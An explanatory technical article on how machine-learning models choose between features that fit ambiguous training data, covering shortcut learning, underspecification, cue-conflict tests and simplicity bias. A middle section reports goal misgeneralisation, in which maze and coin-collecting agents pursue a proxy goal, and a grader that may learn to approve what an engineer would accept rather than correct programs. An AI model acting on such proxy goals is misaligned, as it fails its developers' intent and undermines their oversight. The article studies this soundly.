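# How models choose between features when training data is ambiguous, and how explanations change the choice

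## When training data fits more than one rule

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from inputs paired with labels, the answers it should give. It predicts labels using features, which are properties of the input such as colour, language or sentiment. Often two or more features would produce the same labels in training, so the examples don't determine which one the model should use. The model may then learn a different rule from the one its developers intended, and the difference shows up only on inputs unlike those in training.

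Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose. She labels code samples X and prose samples Y. By accident, all her code has Spanish comments and variable names, and all her prose is in English. Crossing the two features gives four kinds of passage:

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training data, label X | conflict case |
| English | conflict case | training data, label Y |

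Training data is ambiguous when two features explain the labels equally well. Suppose a classifier is trained on Spanish code labeled X and English prose labeled Y. It could get every training passage right by answering X to anything containing code, or by answering X to anything in Spanish. The developer wants the model to use content rather than language, so content is the intended feature. Spanish prose and English code are conflict cases, inputs on which the two features lead to different answers.

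Ordinary testing won't show her which rule the model has learned. It measures accuracy on a random part of the data set aside before training, so the test passages come from the same distribution as the training passages and are also either Spanish code or English prose. Write $L(x)=1$ if passage $x$ is in Spanish and $C(x)=1$ if it contains code. Every passage in this distribution has $L(x)=C(x)$, so both rules score 100%, however large the test set. On the conflict cases $L(x)=1-C(x)$, so exactly one rule is right about each passage and their accuracies add up to 100%. The conflict cases are out-of-distribution, which means they come from a different distribution than the training data. (Many out-of-distribution inputs are not conflict cases. An English sonnet may resemble nothing in the training set and still get a Y from both rules.) She can tell which rule the model has learned only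 from the conflict cases, and a language model trained on passages like these sorted the conflict cases by language.

In a toy experiment with the same structure, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*) trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit the data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position.

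Position was a shortcut here, an unintended feature that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. The pixels alone don't show that position is the wrong choice, because that depends on what people intended. The test could distinguish only between features that it varied separately. Pictures with random object sizes would have ruled out pixel counting but would not have shown whether the model used shape or position.

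### Why some inductive bias is unavoidable

Language and content are not the only rules that fit the developer's data. Her training set fixes the answer in two cells of the grid and leaves it free in the other two, which makes four rules, if each rule treats all passages in a cell alike:

| Answer X if the passage is | Spanish code | English prose | Spanish prose | English code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
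| in Spanish | X | Y | X | Y |
| code | X | Y | Y | X |
| both | X | Y | Y | Y |
| either | X | Y | X | X |

The training labels cannot determine which of the four a model learns. Whatever does determine it is called inductive bias. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and Desjardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. In a neural network, this includes the architecture, the training algorithm and the starting weights, and in a pretrained model also whatever it learned before. Architecture alone can be decisive. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image.

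A learner with no inductive bias would have no reason to prefer any answer on the conflict cases. If each of the four rules in the table is equally likely to be true, any pair of guesses for the last two columns gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the remaining rule, which averages 50%. This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996: averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels, every learner gets 50% on unseen examples.

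*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that general-purpose learning is possible, although the theorem is sometimes taken to mean that it is hopeless. The theorem averages uniformly over all labellings, almost all of which are patternless, whereas real datasets compress well. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, and even language models with random, untrained weights favour sequences that a short program could generate. This is a good explanation of why learning works at all, but it is less help in predicting which rule in the grid a network will learn. A bias towards simplicity counts against "both" and "either", which combine two features, but language and content are both one-feature rules, and it is not obvious which is simpler for a given network.

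### When chance makes the choice

An inductive bias can be strong enough to push every training run towards the same rule, or so weak that chance differences between runs determine which rule the model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for cases where the bias is weak. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

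Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the duration of infection $D$. Early case counts grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten days of infection gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two days, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak for the first pair, and under 5% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the starting value of $D$ determined the forecast.

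The researchers retrained the same neural network on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

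Pixelated images show that the copies differ, but not which features they use. An experiment with BERT, an early language model, gives some evidence about the features. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each result (trained it further on a smaller dataset) twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are. The hundred models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman, and compared the results with the share of women in each profession. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. The data and architecture were identical, and the random seed influenced how much a model relied on gender.

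The paper's evidence about behaviour "in deployment domains", the phrase used in its abstract, comes from stress tests that stand in for deployment. For example, the models that read retinal photographs were tested on images from a type of camera absent from training, but not in clinics.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity from a similar problem, in which the shortcut scores better than the intended rule. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the picture lacked, in which case the best-scoring classifier had to use it, and every retrained copy should show the same defect. When the data is ambiguous, the intended rule scores just as well as the shortcut, so copies can differ, but they don't have to. If the inductive bias strongly favours position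 over shape, every seed will yield a position classifier, so agreement between copies doesn't show that the data settled the question.

### From labels to goals

Rewards can be ambiguous in the same way as labels. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same moves as long as the cheese stays there, but to different moves once it is somewhere else. An agent that then runs to the empty corner shows goal misgeneralisation, which means it has kept its skill but applies it to an unintended goal. The best-known case is the coin-collecting agent, a video-game player that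 learned to head for the coin's usual place.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact definition of the training situation that permits this. They describe the environment as a causal model $\mathcal{M}^*$ of the variables in it. The developers can train on a set $\mathcal{S}$ of distributions over those variables. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, $U$ is the utility function that training rewards, and $\tilde{U}$ is some other utility function. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution $\sigma$:

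$$\text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}:\quad \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*_\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*_\sigma}[\tilde{U}]$$

The grid is a special case. Let $U$ equal 1 when a policy sorts a passage correctly by content, and let $\tilde{U}$ equal 1 when it sorts the passage correctly by language. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only mixtures of Spanish code and English prose, the same policies are optimal for both $U$ and $\tilde{U}$.

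Ambiguity does damage only if the two goals require different behaviour somewhere. Friedl and colleagues say that $\tilde{U}$ diverges substantially from $U$ if there is a distribution on which every policy that maximises $\tilde{U}$ scores far below the best achievable $U$, though they don't quantify "far below". By their definition, an agent goal-misgeneralises if it acts optimally for $U$ on all of $\mathcal{S}$ but on new distributions acts optimally for some other $\tilde{U}$ and scores very badly on $U$. Because the agent must act optimally in both cases, the definition excludes agents that merely become incompetent on new distributions.

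Their Lemma 1 starts from an environment that is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$. It adds the assumption that the training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for $U$ on $\mathcal{S}$. The conclusion is that the strategy may output an agent that goal-misgeneralises. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ on every distribution.
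2. On $\mathcal{S}$ it is also optimal for $U$, because there the optimal policies coincide. So training may output it.
3. By divergence there is a distribution on which it does very badly by $U$. That distribution must lie outside $\mathcal{S}$, since inside $\mathcal{S}$ the agent is optimal for $U$.

This proves that a misgeneralising agent exists and that nothing in its training behaviour excludes it. The argument contains no probabilities, so it does not prove that such an agent is likely. The result depends mostly on the assumption that, as far as the developers know, training is indifferent between all agents that perform equally well. Real training has an inductive bias, which may heavily favour either $U$ or $\tilde{U}$. The lemma does rule out any guarantee based only on good behaviour in training. To get a guarantee, a developer has to widen $\mathcal{S}$ or know something about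 the learner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues work with a looser condition. They write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde{R}}$ for the same quantity under the proxy goal $\tilde{R}$. A maze fails to distinguish the goals if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

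The inclusion doesn't hold in reverse, because an environment can meet the looser condition without being ambiguous in Friedl's sense. Suppose a maze has two equally near pieces of cheese, one of them in the corner, and eating either ends the run. A cheese-seeker can go to either piece, but a corner-seeker must go to the corner, so their sets of optimal policies differ and the maze is not ambiguous in Friedl's sense. Training in it still never penalises the corner-seeker. The looser condition seems more useful, and it is enough for step 2 of the proof above.

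The paper also shows that the ambiguity need not be perfect. Suppose the two goals differ in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes, and training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score. With scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the cheese in those mazes lowers the average score by at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues the corner everywhere can meet that standard. For example, such a policy can pass if the goals differ in one maze in a thousand and training tolerates a shortfall of one per cent. This result, too, only shows what is possible; the paper notes that it does not model inductive bias.

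### Three ways to settle an ambiguity

The developer with the Spanish code can leave the choice to the learner's feature preference, its tendency to follow one feature over another when the data support both. This takes no extra work, and it succeeds if the preference happens to match what she intended.

She can add data, such as Spanish prose with the label Y, which eliminates "in Spanish" and "either" from the table of rules. The remaining rules, "code" and "both", still disagree about English code, so strictly speaking she needs examples from all four cells before the labels fix the rule. She also has to suspect that language is a competitor and be able to label the conflict cases, which sometimes nobody can do. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether programs are correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, "the program is correct"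 and "the engineer would call it correct" fit equally well. The conflict cases are programs whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, so the engineer would label them wrongly.

Or she can supply text that specifies which feature matters. This can be an instruction, which tells the model what task to do or which feature to use, or an explanation, which gives the feature or reason that makes an answer right. The sentence "X means that the passage contains code" excludes three of the four rules, and she can write it without finding any examples of English code. Text can also describe a distinction that no available label expresses, such as the one between a correct program and one the engineer would approve.

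An explanation works only on a learner that already connects its words with the feature, which the star-and-moon network could not do. If she puts her sentence in front of every training passage and changes nothing else, every rule keeps the same training score, and sorting by language still scores 100%. Any effect the sentence has must therefore come through the learner's inductive bias, which now includes whatever the model has learned about how text relates to tasks.

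## Testing which feature a model has learned

To test her model, the developer with the Spanish code has to build conflict cases whose answers can be interpreted in only one way, and building them takes most of the effort. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, did this for 37 features of text, and its procedure is a good template. Its results need some caution because an automated system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran many of the experiments, and because the post's author puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80% and expects at least one conclusion to be wrong.

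### Building the test

1. **Choose two features.** Each needs two clear values, and all four combinations must be possible to write. The 37 features make 666 pairs, of which 663 allowed this.
2. **Build the training cells, where the features agree.** Both labels should be equally common, so that a model gains nothing by favouring one of them.
3. **Build the conflict cases, with equal numbers from each cell.** Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. They put 16 ambiguous examples in the prompt and tested on 1,200 conflict cases, half of each kind.
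4. **Hold other properties constant.** Anything else that differs between the two training cells is a third feature the model could use. The LessWrong author drew the topics for both classes from a single list. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had both intended feature values.
5. **Train several copies with different random seeds.** With in-context learning there is no training run to repeat, so Si and colleagues drew three different sets of examples instead.
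6. **Score every copy on the conflict cases.** Fresh passages from the training cells need scoring too, because a model that fails on those has learned neither rule.

Passage length illustrates step 4. The LessWrong experiment matched passage lengths in the conflict cells but not in the training cells, so a model could still have learned to sort by length. Such a model would give about the same mix of answers in both conflict cells, so it would seem to have no preference between language and content. Matching lengths in the conflict cells therefore keeps sorting by length from being mistaken for a preference for either feature.

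The experiments also included each pair of features matched the other way round, for example with English code as X and Spanish prose as Y. Models usually relied on the same feature in both versions, with some odd exceptions. A model trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones used mood, but a model trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones used confidence. A result from only one pairing may therefore not reflect a general preference for either feature.

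### Scoring the answers

The most direct score is the share of conflict cases on which the model follows a feature. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to passage $x$, and $h(x)$ the answer that feature $h$ predicts. Si and colleagues call the share $h$-accuracy:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of conflict cases where } f(x)=h(x)}{\text{number of all conflict cases}}$$

A share near 50% is hard to interpret. A model with the rule "X if the passage is both Spanish and code" answers Y to every conflict case. This matches the language rule on English code and the content rule on Spanish prose, so the model scores 50% for each feature. A model that always answers Y gets the same score. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, around 40% of the fine-tuned copies collapsed to a single answer when two features were about equally strong. Scoring the two conflict cells separately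 shows when a model gave the same answer in both, and accuracy on the training cells then distinguishes the "both" rule from a constant answer.

At the other end, the share stops at 100% and can't register how firmly the model holds to the feature. The LessWrong post therefore uses the mean log-odds. If a model gives probability $p$ to the answer that language predicts, the log-odds towards language are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, measured in nats. The score is the average over the two conflict cells. Here is an example with invented numbers:

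| Conflict cell | Answer that language predicts | Probability of that answer | Log-odds towards language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish prose | X | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| English code | Y | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Mean | | | 3.04 |

The share followed is already 100%, since language's answer is the more probable one in both cells. Suppose the developer adds an explanation to the training data and both probabilities fall to 0.60. The mean drops from 3.04 to 0.41 nats, but the share stays at 100%. She would miss most of the effect if she only counted answers.

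Averaging over the two cells also cancels any general leaning towards one letter. A leaning of $b$ nats towards X adds $b$ in Spanish prose, where language predicts X, and subtracts $b$ in English code, where language predicts Y. But the average can look like a mild preference for language even when the leaning is strong enough to decide every answer. For example, log-odds of +6 and −4 average to +1, although the model answers X in both cells. The gap between cells in the LessWrong experiments was usually small, with a median of 1.3 nats. The score can also rise when a model becomes more confident without changing its answers. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 nats to the log-odds, so a higher score can result from longer training alone.

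Neither score takes into account how much a model ought to use each feature. If both features are imperfect guides to the label, the best possible classifier may use both. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, handle this by comparing the model with an optimal classifier. Their synthetic data has a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$, and the sign of each predicts the label with a chosen predictivity, meaning how reliably the feature indicates the training label. They then test the model on $n=900$ points spread evenly over all combinations of the two, and compute

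$$\text{reliance}_{\mathcal{M}} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's decision on point $i$. The paper gives reliance a range of −1 to +1, which implies that decisions count as 0 or 1. Points where the features agree add the same amount to both sums, so if both sums are positive, the formula reduces to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of conflict points on which the model follows the shortcut. Reliance is therefore $p$ on a different scale, and the new element is the subtraction.

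Subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance can change the result a great deal. In one setting from the paper, the core feature predicts the label 90% of the time, the shortcut does so 85% of the time, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The definitions imply that the optimal classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of the conflict points, a reliance of −0.67. A model that follows the shortcut on half of them has a reliance of 0, which looks neutral, but its bias is 0.67. Hermann and colleagues used this measure to study how networks trade predictivity against ease of extraction.

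The measure only works when there is one optimal classifier to compare with, but all four rules in the developer's grid are perfect on the training passages. It also takes absolute values, so a model that uses the shortcut backwards gets the same reliance score as one that uses it normally.

### Features a model encodes but doesn't use

Researchers sometimes examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of testing its answers. They train a probe, which is a simple and usually linear classifier, on these activations. If the probe can recover content from them, the model has encoded information about content, but its output may still depend entirely on language.

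A probe is also trained on data, and that data can be ambiguous too. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports on probes that predict how proficient a writer is in a language. Their average agreement with the true grades, where 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on texts from the training distribution and 0.379 on out-of-distribution texts. Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper concludes that the probes had tended to pick up the language and topic of the text. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe has found the intended feature.

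To find out whether the output depends on a feature, the tester has to change that feature and see what happens to the output. One way is to randomise features one at a time. Start with ordinary test passages, which are Spanish code or English prose. Give each passage a language at random, translating where necessary, and leave the content and the correct label alone. Then go back to the originals and randomise content in the same way, keeping the language and the original label. Accuracy falls only if the model was using the feature that became random:

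| Rule the model learned | Original passages | Language randomised | Content randomised | Conflict cases following language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X if Spanish | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| X if code | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| X if both | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Always Y | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rules have the same share of conflict cases but very different results under randomisation. Changing one feature and nothing else is difficult. A clumsy translation may also damage the code, so accuracy could fall because the passages have become strange.

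### Texture against shape

The same difficulty came up in the best-known test of feature preference in images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by combining edges into shapes, a common view until the late 2010s, or by relying on texture, such as fur or skin. The first tests used images without texture. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. These results fit a reliance on texture, but the networks had also never seen silhouettes or line drawings in training.

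The researchers therefore built conflict cases that looked more like photographs. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a second, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, and people and networks sorted them into 16 categories. The score was the percentage of shape answers among all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

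Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its score rose to 81%, so the network could evidently learn shape when texture was no help. They acknowledge in a footnote that many of the conflict images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

These images became the standard test. In March 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues argued in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the test is unreliable.

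The stylised images often fail to show both features clearly. Style transfer gives researchers no control over how much of each feature ends up in the picture. For example, when the algorithm applied elephant-skin texture to a keyboard, the keyboard was no longer visible. Some outlines also survive in what should be pure texture. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. The participants' agreement with one another was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model's apparent preference may therefore only reflect which feature was visible.

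The ratio score doesn't show how well a network recognises either feature. A network that correctly identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The shape score can also rise because the network has become worse at recognising texture.

The test considers only a few preselected classes out of the 1,000 that ImageNet networks can choose from, and this changes their answers. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, leaving out "rabbit" makes "cat" its answer. With all 1,000 classes allowed, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the stylised images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Going by these averages, the restricted list alone raises the shape ratio from 16% to 40%.

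Kim and colleagues propose a replacement with 6,000 images. Ten of its classes are recognisable mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The new score uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all the classes the network can choose from:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

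A correct label in second place counts as 1/2, and one in hundredth place as 1/100. The researchers compute this separately for shape and texture and publish both numbers. They still calculate a preference, which is one sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. Several earlier conclusions change:

| Subject | Stylised images and ratio score | New images and score |
|---|---|---|
| Texture preference of ResNet-50 | 0.77 | 0.49, about neutral |
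| Adversarial training, which makes networks robust to tiny image changes | Raises shape preference | No significant effect |
| Shape preference and accuracy | Opposed when only the training method varies, aligned when only the architecture varies | Aligned in both cases |
| Running a network at lower numerical precision | Raises shape preference | Lowers it, along with sensitivity to both features |

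The criticisms of the old test are convincing, but the case for the new one is weaker. Kim and colleagues validate it partly by checking that each training method has the effect they expected, which favours a test that confirms existing beliefs. They also say their preference score is based on information in "its pure form", so it appears to measure how well a network recognises each feature alone. A network could recognise shape and texture equally well and still classify by texture whenever the two conflict. The scores of 0.49 and 0.77 may therefore measure different things, in which case 0.49 is not evidence that 0.77 is wrong.

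### Different rules from the same data

Even a well-built test shows only what the tested copy of a model has learned. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this result. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

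All the training questions fit both rules. The models also had to copy statements whose grammar the researchers varied. Some statements had a clause in the middle, as in "the unicorn that doesn't sing", which encourages the hierarchical rule. Others had clauses only at the end, which encourages the linear rule. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model on each mixture, using different seeds.

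Every copy scored 100% on new ambiguous questions. On the conflict cases, the copies that stabilised scored either 100% or 0%, so each was applying one rule consistently. When nearly all the copied statements favoured one rule, most copies learned that rule. With a more even mixture, such as one in which 10% of statements were of the linear kind, copies trained on the same data learned the hierarchical rule with some seeds and the linear rule with others.

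Other copies never settled. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy on the conflict cases every 2,000 steps over 300,000 steps of training, and defined instability as the average change between successive measurements:

$$TV = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t-\text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

A run that climbs steadily from 0% to 100% has a $TV$ of about 0.007, and one that jumps between the extremes at every measurement has a $TV$ near 1. In an unstable run, the apparent preference depends on when training stops, even though accuracy on ambiguous questions stays perfect.

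These were small models with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to larger ones. Similar variation has appeared in other set-ups. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained copies of one older type of network that differed only in seed, and the share of conflict cases where a copy chose the right first word ranged from 17% to 90%. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* used a much larger pretrained model, and retraining it on the same data sometimes changed which feature it relied on when the two were close in strength.

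An average over seeds can mislead. A mean of 50% may come from copies of a model that each score about 50%, or from one half that always follow language and another half that always follow content. It is safer to publish each copy's score. Three copies are often too few to show that runs differ. If one run in five learns the other rule, three copies will all agree 52% of the time, and ten copies will all agree 11% of the time.

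## Why networks trained from scratch prefer some features

Unlike a pretrained language model, a network trained from scratch has no earlier training that could explain why it prefers a feature. If it learns the same feature with every seed, the cause must be the way the features appear in the input, the architecture or the training algorithm. Researchers can control all three in small networks, and most of what they know about the mechanism comes from studying those networks.

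### Experiments with redundant features

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, ran an early controlled test on small black-and-white images in three classes. Each image contained scattered pixels and three small symbols, each a plus sign or a cross. Either the position of the pixels (spread evenly, in the centre or in the corner) or the mix of symbols was enough to identify the class. Networks trained on images with both cues scored 96% on images with only the scattered pixels and 33% (chance) on images with only the symbols.

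The networks could learn the symbols, reaching 100% accuracy when no other feature was available, but this took about 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter. Adding layers, up to ten, didn't change the preference, but making the scatter unreliable did. When 23% of the training images had the scatter of a wrong class, a network with 100 hidden neurons scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on scatter alone, so it had learned both.

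Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two standard image networks on pictures of shapes that varied in colour and texture. In some training sets, colour and shape always went together, so that every triangle was red, for example, and either feature predicted the label perfectly. In others, shape and texture went together. The researchers then used probes to find out which feature the networks had encoded. Colour was much easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Sometimes training made the less recoverable feature harder to recover than it had been before.

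Even in untrained networks with random weights, the upper layers also carried the most information about colour, then shape, then texture, so a measurement made before training predicted which feature training would favour. Hermann and Lampinen measured what these networks encoded but did not test their answers on conflict cases. The order also depends on the pictures, since networks trained on ImageNet photographs favoured texture over shape in the cue-conflict test.

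*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as possible with it. If all positive examples have values above zero and all negative ones have values below it, the boundary needs only one piece, at zero. If the classes alternate over five intervals, it needs four.

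Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset had one simple, one-cut feature and, in its default version, 49 complex, four-cut features. Each of the 50 predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on it used only the simple feature. Randomising that feature left them no better than chance at ranking the two classes, while randomising all the complex features together had almost no effect. Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias. It persisted when they added noise that limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, even though the complex features still allowed 100%.

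Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images made by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired the digit zero with cars, and the other paired the digit one with trucks. The networks classified by the digit and ignored the photograph. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training fixed this. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that simplicity bias is this extreme outside their own datasets. The 2019 experiment suggests that it isn't always, because the networks there learned both cues when the simple one was less reliable.

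### Predictivity and availability

Colour and shape differ in many ways, so an experiment that compares them can't show which difference matters. Hermann and colleagues therefore generated data in which they could set each feature's predictivity separately from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

Their procedure starts with a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and draws a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$ from overlapping bell curves:

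$$(z_s, z_c)\,|\,y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c\end{bmatrix},\begin{bmatrix}1 & \sigma_{sc}\\ \sigma_{sc} & 1\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

The means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$ set how often each feature's sign matches the label, and $\sigma_{sc}$ sets how much the two features tend to be wrong on the same examples. A predictivity of 0.90 requires a mean of 1.28, and 0.85 requires 1.04.

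The procedure then encodes both features in an input of 100 numbers. It multiplies each feature $z_i$ by an amplification $\alpha_i$ and a random direction $w_i$ of length one, which gives $e_i=\alpha_i w_i z_i$. Amplification represents both a feature's size and its repetition, such as when many words in a passage show which language it is in. The procedure can also pass $e_i$ through several layers of a random nonlinear network. The number of these layers is the feature's nesting, and a model has to undo them to recover the feature. Finally, the procedure adds the two results to form the input.

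When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks favoured the one with the greater amplification. They also relied on a less predictive shortcut more than the optimal classifier does when the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85, the core feature's was 0.90 and the amplification ratio was 64 to 1.

In this setting, the shortcut wins most of the conflict cases only if the bias is above 0.67. Hermann and colleagues report a bias of 0.53 for one example network. Here that score would mean following the shortcut on about 43% of the conflict points, still far more than the optimal classifier's 16%.

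The effect also appeared in images. In one set, the colours of a circle and a square each indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 over-relied on the larger object even when that object's colour was less reliable. In another, a model classified birds photographed against land or water, and the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the lost accuracy.

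Availability explains little if it only means "whatever networks turn out to use". The 2023 paper comes close to that by defining it as whatever makes a model use a feature more than statistics alone would predict. Researchers can test the idea if they fix or measure availability before training, for example by setting a feature's amplification or nesting, or by measuring how easily the feature can be read from an untrained network.

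### Why the larger feature wins

A linear model with two features can show why a feature's size matters. Suppose each input is $x=(4z_1, z_2)$, where the features $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each +1 or −1. In training, both always equal the label $y$, so they are redundant. The model computes a score $f=4w_1z_1+w_2z_2$ and predicts the label from its sign.

1. For every training example, the score times the label is $m = yf = 4w_1+w_2$. This number is the margin, and it is large when the model is confidently right.
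2. Training lowers a loss $\ell(m)$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $4\eta g$ to $w_1$ and $\eta g$ to $w_2$, where $g=-\ell'(m)$.
3. Both weights start at zero and share the same $g$ at every step, so they always have the form $w_1=4c$ and $w_2=c$. Their ratio is 4:1.
4. Each weight then multiplies its own input, which gives

$$f = 16c\,z_1 + c\,z_2.$$

The larger feature contributes 16 times as much to the score as the smaller one, because amplitude both increases the weight and multiplies it. On a conflict case $z_2=-z_1$, so the score is $15c\,z_1$ and the model follows the larger feature every time. It is also nearly as confident as on a training example, where the score has size $17c$. Training longer doesn't help, because it changes $c$ but not the 16:1 ratio.

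In general, features of amplitude $a_1$ and $a_2$ contribute in the ratio $a_1^2:a_2^2$. If the amplitudes are equal, the contributions cancel whenever the features conflict. A model with small random starting weights would then follow whichever feature those weights favoured. This is one way the random seed could determine which of two similarly strong features a model follows.

### Why linear models can still be nearly unbiased

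The 16:1 ratio seems to contradict another result in the 2023 paper, where linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature. The data explains the difference. Let $u_1=4w_1$ and $u_2=w_2$, so that the score is simply $u_1z_1+u_2z_2$. A step of gradient descent on the loss $L$ changes these contributions by

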